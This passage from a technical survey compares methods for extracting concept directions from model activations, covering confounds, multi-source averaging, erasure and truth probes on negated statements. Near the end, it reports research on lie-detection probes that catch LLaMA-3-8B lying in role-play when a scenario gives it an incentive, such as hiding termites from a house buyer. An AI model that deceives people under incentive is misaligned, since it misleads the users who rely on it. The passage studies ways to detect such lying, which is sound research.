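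A concept may also need more than one dimension. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, whose experiments concern language models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt, give a result for this case. Let $U$ be a matrix with $r$ orthonormal columns that span the concept subspace. Task $t$ uses its own mixture $\beta_t$ of those columns to produce labels from inputs with covariance $\Lambda$:

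$$y = (U\beta_t)\cdot x + \varepsilon$$

Averaging $xy$ within task $t$ gives the vector $\Lambda U \beta_t$. Multiplying by $\Lambda^{-1}$ leaves $U\beta_t$, which lies in the concept subspace. The vectors from $r$ or more sufficiently different tasks span the whole subspace. The proposition assumes that $\Lambda$ is known and the same in every task, that the mixtures together cover all $r$ dimensions, and that the noise is uncorrelated with the inputs.

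It recovers the subspace but not a basis. Any rotation of the columns of $U$, with the matching rotation of the mixtures, produces the same data, so the data cannot identify a single axis within the subspace as "the" concept. If the mixtures average to zero over the tasks, pooling would lose even the subspace, because tasks that use a direction with opposite signs cancel and the pooled average of $xy$ is zero.

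The result also does not separate confounds from the concept, because the subspace is defined to include whatever predicts the label in at least one task. In the toy model, the four sources would yield their full span, including the confounds.

### Assumptions that real datasets break

The assumption that confounds are unrelated across sources is probably the least safe. Researchers often build their datasets with the same templates, the same labelling conventions or text generated by the same language model, and any of these can introduce the same confound into every dataset. The likelihood of the text, which tracked truth in the city sentences, may also be a shared confound. Ten datasets about different subjects may then amount to far fewer independent sources, and averaging their directions will stop improving the estimate while it is still far from the concept direction.

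Few existing collections are filtered from one base distribution. City sentences and film reviews, for example, differ in length, style and format before anyone selects for truth. The theorem of Rajendran and colleagues fits better when researchers label a large, mixed body of text and select from it.

The invariance methods need more sources than confound dimensions, and nobody knows how many dimensions the confounds in a text dataset span. Experiments with concept directions commonly use between two and a few dozen sources. These methods can handle a confound that varies along one or two known dimensions, such as answer format, but probably not an open-ended mixture of topic, style and length.

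In practice, researchers have to estimate the covariance. An estimate from a few hundred examples in several thousand dimensions has no inverse, so they have to regularise it or first reduce the number of dimensions, and both steps affect the resulting subspace.

All the methods built on $d_k = c + s_k$ also assume that $c$ is the same vector in every source. If a model encodes truth differently in arithmetic and in geography, the average lies between the two directions, and a method that discards whatever varies between sources will discard part of the concept. Researchers need outside knowledge to tell whether the concept or a confound varies between sources, and that knowledge is easiest to have when they put both in the data themselves.

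## Tests in which the right answer is known

If researchers set how often a confound accompanies a concept, they can check whether a method has avoided the confound. *Extracting Representations in LLMs Robust to Distribution Shifts* evaluates Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE) this way. CARE splits the representation of a concept into an invariant direction, which all environments (sources) share, and environment-specific directions, which capture how the representation varies with context. The two test tasks are subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys", and detecting harmful prompts. In both tasks, the correlation between the concept label and an attribute of the environment varies across datasets.

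A small calculation shows why varying this correlation helps. Suppose the concept and the environment each shift activations by 2, along perpendicular unit vectors $c$ and $u$, with noise of variance 1. In the training data, 90% of the positive examples and 10% of the negative ones come from environment A. The pooled difference in means is then $2c + 1.6u$. The table gives AUROC values for test sets with different mixes.

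| Positives from A / negatives from A | Pooled difference in means | The concept itself |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% (as in training) | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 10% / 90% | 0.64 | 0.92 |

On data with the training mix, the contaminated direction scores higher than the concept itself. The problem appears only when the mix changes.

The abstract reports that CARE performs robustly under such shifts, both in measuring a concept and in intervening on it, but gives no figures. Like every method of combining sources, CARE relies on an assumption about the confounds. If the assumption were, for example, that the environment-specific parts sum to zero, the invariant direction would be the average of the sources' directions.

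According to the abstract, fitting a CARE model also shows whether a concept has a unified representation or needs several directions. In ordinary data, however, a confound could also produce a large environment-specific part.

### Recovering the members of a concept

*MaxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) used six concepts whose members a researcher can list: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. For each member, GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences ending in that member's name, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt." The researchers cut off the last word and recorded the activation just before it.

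They then hid part of each concept during extraction. For the four concepts with categories, five of the ten splits left out a whole category, such as one class of animals, and the other five left out random members. For days and years, the splits left out random values.

Two of the ten methods return a single direction: the difference in means between texts with and without the concept, and ReFT-r1, a direction trained to steer the model. Five return an affine subspace, which is a subspace moved away from the origin:

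$$\{\,b + Lz : z \in \mathbb{R}^k\,\}$$

The offset $b$ is the mean activation of the concept's examples, and the columns of $L$ are up to 16 directions within the concept. One method for finding these directions takes the difference between the mean activations of every pair of members, such as lion and sparrow, and keeps the leading singular vectors of the differences. Other methods for finding them are PCA, factor analysis and two kinds of linear probe. The remaining three methods use features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary), a mixture of Gaussian clusters, and a curve fitted through the members' means, which requires members with a natural order.

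To test a representation, Appapogu and colleagues sampled points $p$ from it and moved the model's activation $h$ part of the way towards each one:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha p$$

They did this with 30 points for each of five ordinary instructions unrelated to the concept. A language model graded the answers on the three criteria that Wu and colleagues used for steered text. It also graded the diversity of the members and categories mentioned, again from 0 to 2, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of all four grades. The same model counted "unseen" members, those absent from the training split. These are the results for Gemma-3-1B, the smallest of the four models.

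| Method | Overall score | Unseen animals | Unseen countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 6 | 4 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.99 | 36 | 24 |
| Difference in means, one direction | 1.04 | 41 | 11 |
| Mixture of Gaussian clusters | 1.40 | 61 | 65 |
| Differences between members, with offset | 1.59 | 72 | 36 |

The other four affine methods scored between 1.54 and 1.58. The affine methods did better than single directions, but the counts of unseen members are weaker evidence of recovery than they seem. Gemma can already name many animals, so pushing it towards "animal" in general will produce names that weren't in the training data. A method that makes the model mention the concept more often also has more chances to produce an unseen member. The average grade for concept presence across the six concepts was 1.64 for the differences between members and 0.63 for the single difference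 in means, which is a proportionally larger gap than that between 72 and 41 unseen animals.

Days of the week are a cleaner case because the list is short and complete. Fitting the curve with some days missing lowered the overall score from 1.93 to 1.84 in Gemma-3-27B, from 1.73 to 1.64 in Qwen-3.5-4B and from 1.71 to 1.69 in Llama-3.1-8B. The curve fitted to the remaining days apparently passes close enough to the missing days to be useful.

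The comparison between one direction and several also changes whether there is an offset, because the single directions have none. Appapogu and colleagues tried a baseline that keeps the offset but samples around it equally in all directions, without a learned $L$. It scored 1.39 in Gemma-3-1B, about two thirds of the way from the single difference in means to the best affine method, so the location of the concept matters at least as much in this model as the directions within it. The baseline did much worse in the other three models, so the directions matter more there.

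The offset is the mean of positive examples only, so it also includes whatever else those sentences have in common, such as GPT-5's phrasing and the position before a final noun. There are no negative examples to cancel these features out. They may lower the scores only slightly, so a good score doesn't show that they are absent.

### Different subspaces from the same data

Different estimators can give different results on the same data. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines four measures for comparing the subspaces that different estimators find, all of which rely on linear probes.

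| Measure | What it records | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy for the concept inside its subspace | As high as with the full activations |
| Leakage | Accuracy for the concept after removal of the subspace | No better than guessing the commonest class |
| Purity | Error rate for another concept inside the subspace | As high as when guessing |
| Interference | Error rate for another concept after removal | As low as with the full activations |

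The first test uses short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders. BERT, a language model from 2018, turns each biography into one vector. The researchers estimated the gender and profession subspaces on one set of biographies, trained the probes on a second and measured their accuracy on a third.

Logistic regression and LEACE (the least-squares erasure method) both had the best possible retention for gender and profession. LEACE also had close to the lowest possible leakage, but a probe could still recover substantial information about both concepts after the logistic-regression subspaces were removed. Retention alone therefore can't show that a method has found the gender subspace. The two methods found different subspaces with full retention, and a description of the shape of one may not hold for the other.

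This can happen when activations encode a concept redundantly. Suppose gender shifts two coordinates by 2 each, and the noise has variance 1 in the first and 9 in the second. Logistic regression relies mostly on the less noisy coordinate, with weights proportional to (9, 1), and classifies 85% of examples correctly, which is the best a linear classifier can do here. Once that direction is removed, a new classifier still gets 62% right by using the noisier coordinate.

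LEACE avoids this by using one direction to read the concept and another to remove it. For a concept with two values, let $\Delta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, and centre the activations $x$ on their mean. The part that LEACE removes is

$$Px = \Delta\,\frac{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta}$$

The amount to remove depends on the score along $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, the logistic-regression direction, but the component removed lies along the difference in means. In the example, a probe on $Px$ reaches the full 85%, and a probe on the remainder gets 50%.

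This guarantee covers only the data used to compute the means and covariance. Naowarat and colleagues found that LEACE leaks on new data. They also tested all five of their estimators on HuBERT, a speech model. Many of the estimators found subspaces that contained the information about phones (speech sounds) and little about the speaker. None found a subspace that captured speaker identity well when tested on speakers absent from training. A likely reason is that a language has a small, fixed set of phones, which can all appear in the training data, whereas new speakers can differ in ways that the training speakers did not.

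### Checking a direction against the true one

A direction can have low leakage and high retention without matching the effect of adding the concept. Researchers can measure that effect in images, because they can add something to a picture and leave the rest unchanged. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs. They also brightened 20% of the images in one class of a collection of hand X-rays, and used artificial pictures of birds with interchangeable parts. For each image, the true direction is the activation with the concept minus the activation without it.

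They compared two kinds of concept activation vector (CAV), the usual name for a concept direction in image research. Most CAVs are the weights of a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activation. A "pattern-CAV" reverses the regression and predicts each coordinate of the activation $a$ from the label $t$:

$$h_{\text{pat}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a, t)}{\operatorname{Var}(t)}$$

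For a yes–no label this is the difference in means, up to a scale factor, but the formula also works for graded labels.

The researchers compared the pattern-CAV and the classifier weights with the true directions in VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers. In every layer and for all three datasets, the pattern-CAV had the higher cosine similarity with the true direction, but the classifier weights had the higher AUROC. Choosing between them by AUROC would therefore have selected the worse estimate of the direction.

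One reason for this, shown in the earlier example of truth and fame, is that classifier weights tilt to cancel unrelated variation. Pahde and colleagues identify another, which is that the weights depend on the scale of the coordinates. Suppose a classifier has learned the weights (2, 0.1) for a concept that affects only the first coordinate. These weights point 3 degrees away from the concept. If the first coordinate becomes 1,000 times larger, the classifier needs a weight of only 0.002 on it to make the same predictions, and the new weights (0.002, 0.1) point 89 degrees away. The difference in means doesn't have this problem, because its first coordinate also becomes 1,000 times larger.

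Errors in a concept direction can lead to false conclusions about what a model uses. In one two-dimensional example, the model being tested is a classifier with weights (1, −1), and the concept lies along (1, 1), so adding the concept has no effect on the output. A sensitivity test with the pattern-CAV correctly gave zero. With a CAV from a linear classifier, the result changed with the direction of an unrelated source of variation, even though the model being tested stayed the same.

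Pahde and colleagues also used the directions to stop image classifiers from relying on the timestamp. They fine-tuned each classifier, penalizing how sensitive its output was to the concept direction, then tested it on skin images that all had the timestamp.

| Network | Accuracy without correction | With logistic-regression CAV | With pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
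| ResNet50 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Accuracy on images without timestamps changed by at most 0.02. The large gain in VGG16 is not typical, as the two kinds of CAV performed almost equally well in ResNet50 and the Vision Transformer. The Vision Transformer's architecture is the closest of the four to a language model's, so these results are weak evidence of how much the choice of CAV would matter for text.

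Like the difference in means, a pattern-CAV includes any confound that correlates with the label. If all the images with timestamps showed melanomas and most of the comparison images showed harmless moles, the pattern-CAV for timestamps would also include features of melanoma.

### Cleaning a single dataset

Some methods try to remove confounds without collecting a second source. One is Contrastive Covariance Steering, the method that Xenos and colleagues tested on a skewed mix of topics. It discounts directions along which the other concepts' examples also spread, and "spread" includes two things, as the scatter matrix of concept $j$ shows:

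$$S_j = \Sigma_j + \delta_j\delta_j^\top$$

Here $\Sigma_j$ is the covariance within concept $j$ and $\delta_j$ is that concept's distance from the common centre. The method therefore penalises a direction if the other concepts' examples vary along it or if those concepts lie far from the common centre along it.

Xenos and colleagues also compared the method with six other steering methods in three language models and four domains, and it scored highest in all 12 combinations of model and domain. On the concepts from AXBENCH in Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.84 out of 2, compared with 0.53 for the best alternative and 0.48 for the difference in means. Asking the model to include the concept scored higher, at 1.03. In a blind study, 23 people rated 296 of the texts and ranked the methods in the same order as the language-model judge.

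Some of the method's wins depended on tuning it for each concept. With one fixed setting, it scored 76.5 out of 100 on personality traits in Gemma-2-9B, slightly below the difference in means, which scored 77.2. Tuning raised the method's score to 82.4. Xenos and colleagues tuned the other methods too, so the comparison is fair, but the method needs evaluation data to perform best.

The method keeps any confound that occurs only in the target's examples, and it can also discard parts of the target concept that other concepts share. Suppose six emotions differ along a direction for unpleasantness, with anger, disgust, fear and sadness at 1 and happiness and surprise at −2. Anger has a squared distance of 1 from the centre, while the other five average 2.2. If all the emotions vary equally around their means and the penalty has its standard weight of 1, the method removes unpleasantness from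 the vector for anger. This may be acceptable for steering, where the aim is often to produce anger specifically. On the emotion benchmark in Gemma-2-9B, the method scored 89.4 against 78.9 for the best alternative. But the vector would be an incomplete account of how the model represents anger.

Another way to clean a dataset is to pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder, discard the features that seem irrelevant, and compute a difference in means or train a probe on what remains. The autoencoder learns its features from a large body of general text, so it may have separate features for a concept and a confound that occur together in the contrastive dataset.

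The researcher must then decide which features to keep, and can use the labels to do so. For their benchmark, Appapogu and colleagues ranked features by their Matthews correlation with the label, a measure of agreement between two yes–no variables. This filters out features that are unrelated to the label, but not confounds. Suppose a feature for the concept is active in 70% of the positive examples and none of the negative ones, while a feature for a confound is active in 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. Their correlations with the label are 0.73 and 0.80, so the confound ranks higher. Filtering also fails if the autoencoder has no separate feature for the concept, or if it discards part of the concept as reconstruction error.

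A confound can even coincide almost completely with the contrast used to extract the direction. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes such a case for logical inference, in which a model decides whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The two groups of examples are the model's successes and failures. If nearly all the failures belong to one class, subtracting the groups gives approximately

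$$v \approx \mu_{\text{entailment}} - \mu_{\text{contradiction}}$$

A vector intended to improve reasoning may just push the model towards one answer. Changing the extraction method to use the first principal component did not prevent this, and accuracy on entailment fell to 44.2%.

One proposed remedy is to remove the directions that produce the answer words, but this requires knowing in advance that the answer is the confound. The others change the examples, either by balancing successes and failures within each class or by swapping the labels in the templates. In the toy model, the invariance method isolated the concept only once it had a source in which the confound was reversed, and swapped labels provide such a source.

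## True and false statements with their opposites and negations

Research on true and false statements in 2023 provides the earliest well-documented case of a second dataset changing the recovered direction. For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they built true sentences from tables of properties and made false ones by taking a value from another row, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34 instead of 1. For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, and two people checked the answers.

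They trained a small neural network on the activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model. Each test used a held-out source, because the network had not been trained on that topic. But almost all the statements were affirmative, so the six topics were a single source in that respect.

### Probes that failed on "not"

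*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA-30B, and an additional set of 10,000 statements about capitals. It then negated some of the scientific facts and company statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracies averaged over three layers.

| Topic | Affirmative statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, other topic's negations in training |
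|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.9% | 38.5% | 56.5% |
| Companies | 74.3% | 48.2% | 59.7% |

When probes trained only on affirmative statements were tested on negated ones, their accuracy fell by 43 points on facts and 26 on companies, and five of the six did worse than guessing. A second set of probes was also trained on the other topic's negated statements and on the affirmative form of every test statement. Their accuracy still fell by 20 points on average. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in general.

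They also tried CCS, which uses no labels, on pairs of a statement and its negation, where it was 50% to 57% accurate. At two of the three layers, the probes gave affirmative statements an average probability of at least 0.97 and negated ones at most 0.04, so they had learned to detect negation. Subtracting each group's average was supposed to prevent this. Having both forms in the data is therefore not enough if the method doesn't use the truth labels.

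### Why an opposite cancels a confound

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements together with their opposites. Two of their datasets, larger_than and smaller_than, compare numbers written as words. One pair of numbers gives four statements:

| Statement | True? | Is the first number the larger one? |
|---|---|---|
| Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. | Yes | Yes |
| Fifty-four is larger than eighty-one. | No | No |
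| Eighty-one is smaller than fifty-four. | No | Yes |
| Fifty-four is smaller than eighty-one. | Yes | No |

In the first two rows the answers to the two questions are identical, so no number of larger_than statements can distinguish truth from the order of the numbers. In the last two rows the answers are opposite. If truth contributes $c$ to the difference in means and order contributes $s$, then

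$$d_{\text{larger}} = c + s, \qquad d_{\text{smaller}} = c - s, \qquad \tfrac12\,(d_{\text{larger}} + d_{\text{smaller}}) = c$$

Two sources thus recover the concept exactly, even if $s$ is twice as long as $c$. With unrelated confounds of that length, two sources would reach a cosine of only 0.58. The confound cancels completely only if it is equally strong in both sources and the sources have equal weight. If $s$ is twice as long as $c$ in one source and 1.5 times as long in the other, the cosine is 0.97. If $s$ is twice as long as $c$ in both, but there are three times as many larger_than statements as smaller_than statements, the cosine falls to 0.71.

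In plots of LLaMA-2-13B's activations, true and false statements separated along opposite directions in the two datasets, as they would if $s$ were much longer than $c$. Marks and Tegmark used three methods to train probes on both datasets. With each method, the probes nevertheless classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy, both in this model and in LLaMA-2-70B. This is a demanding held-out-source test because number comparisons and translations have little in common besides being true or false.

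Adding smaller_than to larger_than also raised the average accuracy on the remaining datasets. This addition doubled the number of examples, but more larger_than statements would have had the same confound as the original ones. Adding negations to the city statements helped mainly on negated Spanish statements. This is weaker evidence, because the probes may just have benefited from training on sentences with "not".

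Negation also reverses the correlation between truth and the confound of text probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is still France, which makes the statement false. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation is 0.85 for the city statements and −0.63 for their negations. For the Spanish vocabulary statements, it changes from 0.95 to −0.89 when they are negated.

To check whether truth probes were only detecting likely text, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset called "likely" from nonfactual text that ends in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token. Probes trained on it did well on the Spanish statements, where likelihood and truth nearly coincide, but worse than chance on some datasets where likelihood and truth are negatively correlated. A likelihood direction therefore can't explain why the truth probes transfer.

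Adding opposites to a dataset did not always improve steering. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding negations to the city statements made the difference-in-means direction better at getting the model to treat false Spanish statements as true, raising its effect from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding smaller_than to larger_than lowered the effect from 0.71 to 0.26, even though classification of the same Spanish statements improved. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

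### A shared direction and one that reverses

These results left open whether a model has one general truth direction or separate ones for affirmative and negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed a model with two directions. They used six topics, each with an affirmative and a negated dataset, and approximated the activation of statement $j$ in dataset $i$ by

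$$\hat a_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the dataset's mean activation, $\tau_{ij}$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p_i$ is the polarity, +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated statements. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both polarities. Along the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$, true affirmative statements score higher than false ones, but with negated statements the order is reversed.

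Subtracting the mean of the false statements from that of the true ones gives one equation for each polarity:

$$d_A = 2\,(t_G + t_P), \qquad d_N = 2\,(t_G - t_P)$$

Adding and subtracting them yields both directions:

$$t_G = \tfrac14\,(d_A + d_N), \qquad t_P = \tfrac14\,(d_A - d_N)$$

Affirmative statements alone give only the first equation, and any two vectors that add up to $d_A/2$ satisfy it. Bürger and colleagues fitted all topics together by least squares. When every dataset has the same size and equal numbers of true and false statements, this fit gives the same formulas, with $d_A$ and $d_N$ averaged over topics.

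The model also predicts what happens when a researcher applies the affirmative direction to negated statements. The gap between true and false along that direction is proportional to

$$d_A \cdot d_N = 4\left(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2\right)$$

If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. If they are equally long, the probe does no better than chance, and if $t_G is longer, it transfers at least partly. Marks and Tegmark had seen all three cases in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and finally they aligned.

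Adding a few negations to the training data changes the resulting direction little. If a fraction $q$ of the training statements are affirmative, the pooled difference in means is proportional to $t_G + (2q-1)\,t_P$. In the test on negated facts, Levinstein and Herrmann had trained on 550 negations and about 16,000 affirmative statements, so $2q-1$ was about 0.93. The formula doesn't strictly apply to their probes, which were neural networks, but the imbalance probably contributed to the poor result. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, $t_P$ cancels and the difference in means is proportional to $t_G$, so there is no need to fit the two-term model.

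Bürger and colleagues tested the directions at layer 12 of LLaMA-3-8B, leaving out one topic at a time. AUROC along $t_G$ was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along $t_P$, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Their classifier, which also adjusts its cut-off for polarity, was 93.9% accurate on unseen topics. Logistic regression trained on the same balanced data reached 94.6%, and the difference in means reached 92.2%, so the choice of training data mattered more than which of these methods was used.

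The sum of two unrelated directions, one for each polarity, would classify statements of both polarities, as in the earlier example of sources with orthogonal directions. Good scores on both polarities would therefore not be enough to show that they share a direction.

Other kinds of statements help decide between these explanations. Bürger and colleagues found that true and false number comparisons from larger_than and smaller_than separate along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$. With only two unrelated directions, number comparisons would have to shift by the same amount along both, which seems less likely than a single shared direction. The general direction also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or" and to German translations. In a PCA of truth-related differences, two components explained over 60% of the variance, and adding these statements didn't produce a large third component.

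### Confounds that negation leaves in place

Negation removes only what reverses with it. Suppose a model also represents whether people commonly believe a statement, and this contributes $b$. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in Canada" are both true and commonly believed, so $b$ has the same sign for both polarities:

$$d_A = c + b + s, \qquad d_N = c + b - s$$

The sum removes $s$ and keeps $c + b$. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that may coincide with truth in such data, such as being easy to verify online or socially acceptable to assert. They doubt that better datasets can rule out all of these, because researchers can only train on statements they can label with confidence. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief with their data.

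Bürger and colleagues found direct evidence that confounds remain. After they removed both $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the activations, a linear direction could still separate true from false city statements, but that direction failed on other topics. Each topic apparently has its own features that correlate with truth. Averaging over six topics reduces their influence but may not eliminate it. Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

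They also applied the classifier to replies that LLaMA-3-8B gave in role-play, for example as an estate agent selling a house with termites. It classified 94% of 104 unambiguous replies correctly. However, the model lied mostly when the scenario gave it an incentive to lie, so the classifier could have been detecting the incentive instead. Only six honest replies came from scenarios with an incentive. The classifier got 82% of these right on average over repeated training runs, which is some evidence that it was not just detecting the incentive, but six replies is a very small sample.

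Bürger later co-wrote a harder test, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). It uses 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing probes it tested failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character prompt.

### Replications in other models and layers

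Two studies reproduced parts of the result in Gemma-2-9B. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 along $t_G$ even when the prompt instructed the model to deceive. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes on affirmative and negated statements and tested them on fourteen new datasets. Bürger and colleagues' classifier gave steady results in the later layers, while logistic regression's accuracy fluctuated from layer to layer.

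In the single-author preprint *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found a strong reversal in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where $t_G$ scored 0.954. The cosine between $d_A$ and $d_N$ was −0.415. If these two vectors are equally long, $t_P$ must be about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$.

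Vicidomini also ran PCA on true–false differences from pairs of both polarities. The first component had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and only 0.157 with $t_G$. The two-term model explains this result. The differences are $2(t_G + t_P)$ and $2(t_G - t_P)$, and PCA squares them, so $t_P$ doesn't cancel and the longer of $t_G$ and $t_P$ becomes the first component. A difference in means over the same two sources would have removed the confound, $t_P$.

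In more capable models, training on affirmative statements alone may be enough. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They therefore attribute the earlier failures to the language models rather than the probes. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which under the two-term model requires only that $t_G$ be longer than $t_P$.

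How well a probe transfers to negated statements also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes' AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but they transferred well in the middle layers. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied in LLaMA-3-8B, each explained about 33%, and in later layers $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$.

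Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional subspace as a stage in the model's processing, not a general property of truth directions. Their result also means that a researcher with only affirmative statements could avoid this confound by choosing a later layer. However, the researcher could not use accuracy on affirmative statements to tell which layers are late enough, because that accuracy was already nearly perfect at layer 4, where the same probes misclassified almost all the negated statements.

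## Truthfulness across different tasks

Researchers disagree about whether any truth direction works across tasks as different as statements about cities and arithmetic word problems. These tasks differ in nearly every way, whereas a statement and its negation have almost the same subject, length and format. Some researchers conclude that language models have one truth direction for all tasks, others that they have a separate one for each.

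### Forty-one training datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early argument for a single direction in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. A hyperplane here is the boundary at right angles to a direction, so a universal hyperplane amounts to one truth direction for every task. They collected 49 datasets of correct and incorrect answers, covering 17 tasks, and held out three whole tasks for testing: short-answer questions, summarisation and sentence completion. The table gives the average accuracy on the eight datasets of the held-out tasks for LLaMA-2-7B-chat, where guessing gives 50%.

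| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All datasets, including the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |

The logistic-regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but barely better than guessing elsewhere. Training with 41 datasets from other tasks raised accuracy to about 70%, compared with 65% for asking the model whether each answer was correct. The difference in means did better in Mistral-7B, at 77%. In LLaMA-2-13B-chat it reached 74%, only slightly above the 73% from asking the model.

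The variety of training tasks seems to have mattered more than the number of examples. Accuracy generally rose with the number of tasks, while ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The earlier calculation, which assumed equal noise in every dimension, had suggested that the number of examples would matter more.

"Universal" is still too strong a word for these results. The difference-in-means results average 70.5% but range from 58.5% on one set of questions to 82.6% on another. The probe's input also combined the outputs of many attention heads (components that move information between tokens) into one long vector, and Liu and colleagues chose the heads that did best on the individual training datasets. A single direction in that vector space can combine signals found in different heads for different tasks.

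A shared confound may also have helped, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the false answers for most of the datasets that required written answers. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on all the datasets, it classified summaries as correct or incorrect with 96% and 99% accuracy on the two summarisation datasets. That is suspiciously high for a judgement of truth, and the model may have learned to recognise GPT-4's style.

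### Seven tasks and seven probes

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They used four sets of questions on general topics (Natural Questions, SimpleQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD), one on biology (BioASQ) and two on arithmetic (SVAMP and the harder GSM8K). The models answered the questions, and a judge model compared each answer with the reference answer. For each task, they trained a logistic-regression probe to tell the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Their main results come from the last layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, at the token that ends the answer. Results were similar with two other models, an earlier layer and the preceding token.

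Probes transferred among Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA, but the biology and arithmetic probes mostly did not transfer. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes, which transferred well, had a similarity above 0.7. Across all pairs, cosine similarity and transfer had a correlation of 0.59.

Random vectors in a space this large have cosines close to 0, so a cosine of 0.4 would be strong evidence that two probes have something in common. Azizian and colleagues describe a cosine below 0.5 as near-orthogonal, although 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

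They also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. These probes classified about as well as the ordinary ones, but most pairs shared less than 15% of the coordinates they used. This low overlap is limited evidence that the probes rely on different signals, because sparse probes for the same signal can use different coordinates. If two coordinates carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep only the slightly better one, which may differ from task to task.

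The experiments on combined tasks are more relevant to multi-source directions. In the first, the researchers trained a linear probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh. Whichever task was held out, the probe did substantially worse than one trained on that task. A more flexible classifier, which could send different inputs to 16 small neural networks, did no better than the linear probe, even when the researchers chose its settings using the test task.

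They then asked whether the target task's direction could be assembled from the others. They took the six other probes $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_6$ and restricted the new probe to

$$\theta_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \alpha_i \theta_i$$

The six weights $\alpha_i$ and an offset were fitted to labelled examples from the target task. The combination still did worse than an unrestricted probe trained on that task, so the best direction for the target was not in the span of the other directions.

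Azizian and colleagues also trained one probe on all seven tasks. It performed only slightly worse than the seven separate probes, and about as well as the sum of their weight vectors. They think this confirms that the directions are nearly orthogonal, because overlapping directions would interfere destructively when added. But directions interfere destructively only when they oppose one another. If each probe's weight vector is a shared vector plus a task-specific part, the shared parts reinforce one another in the sum.

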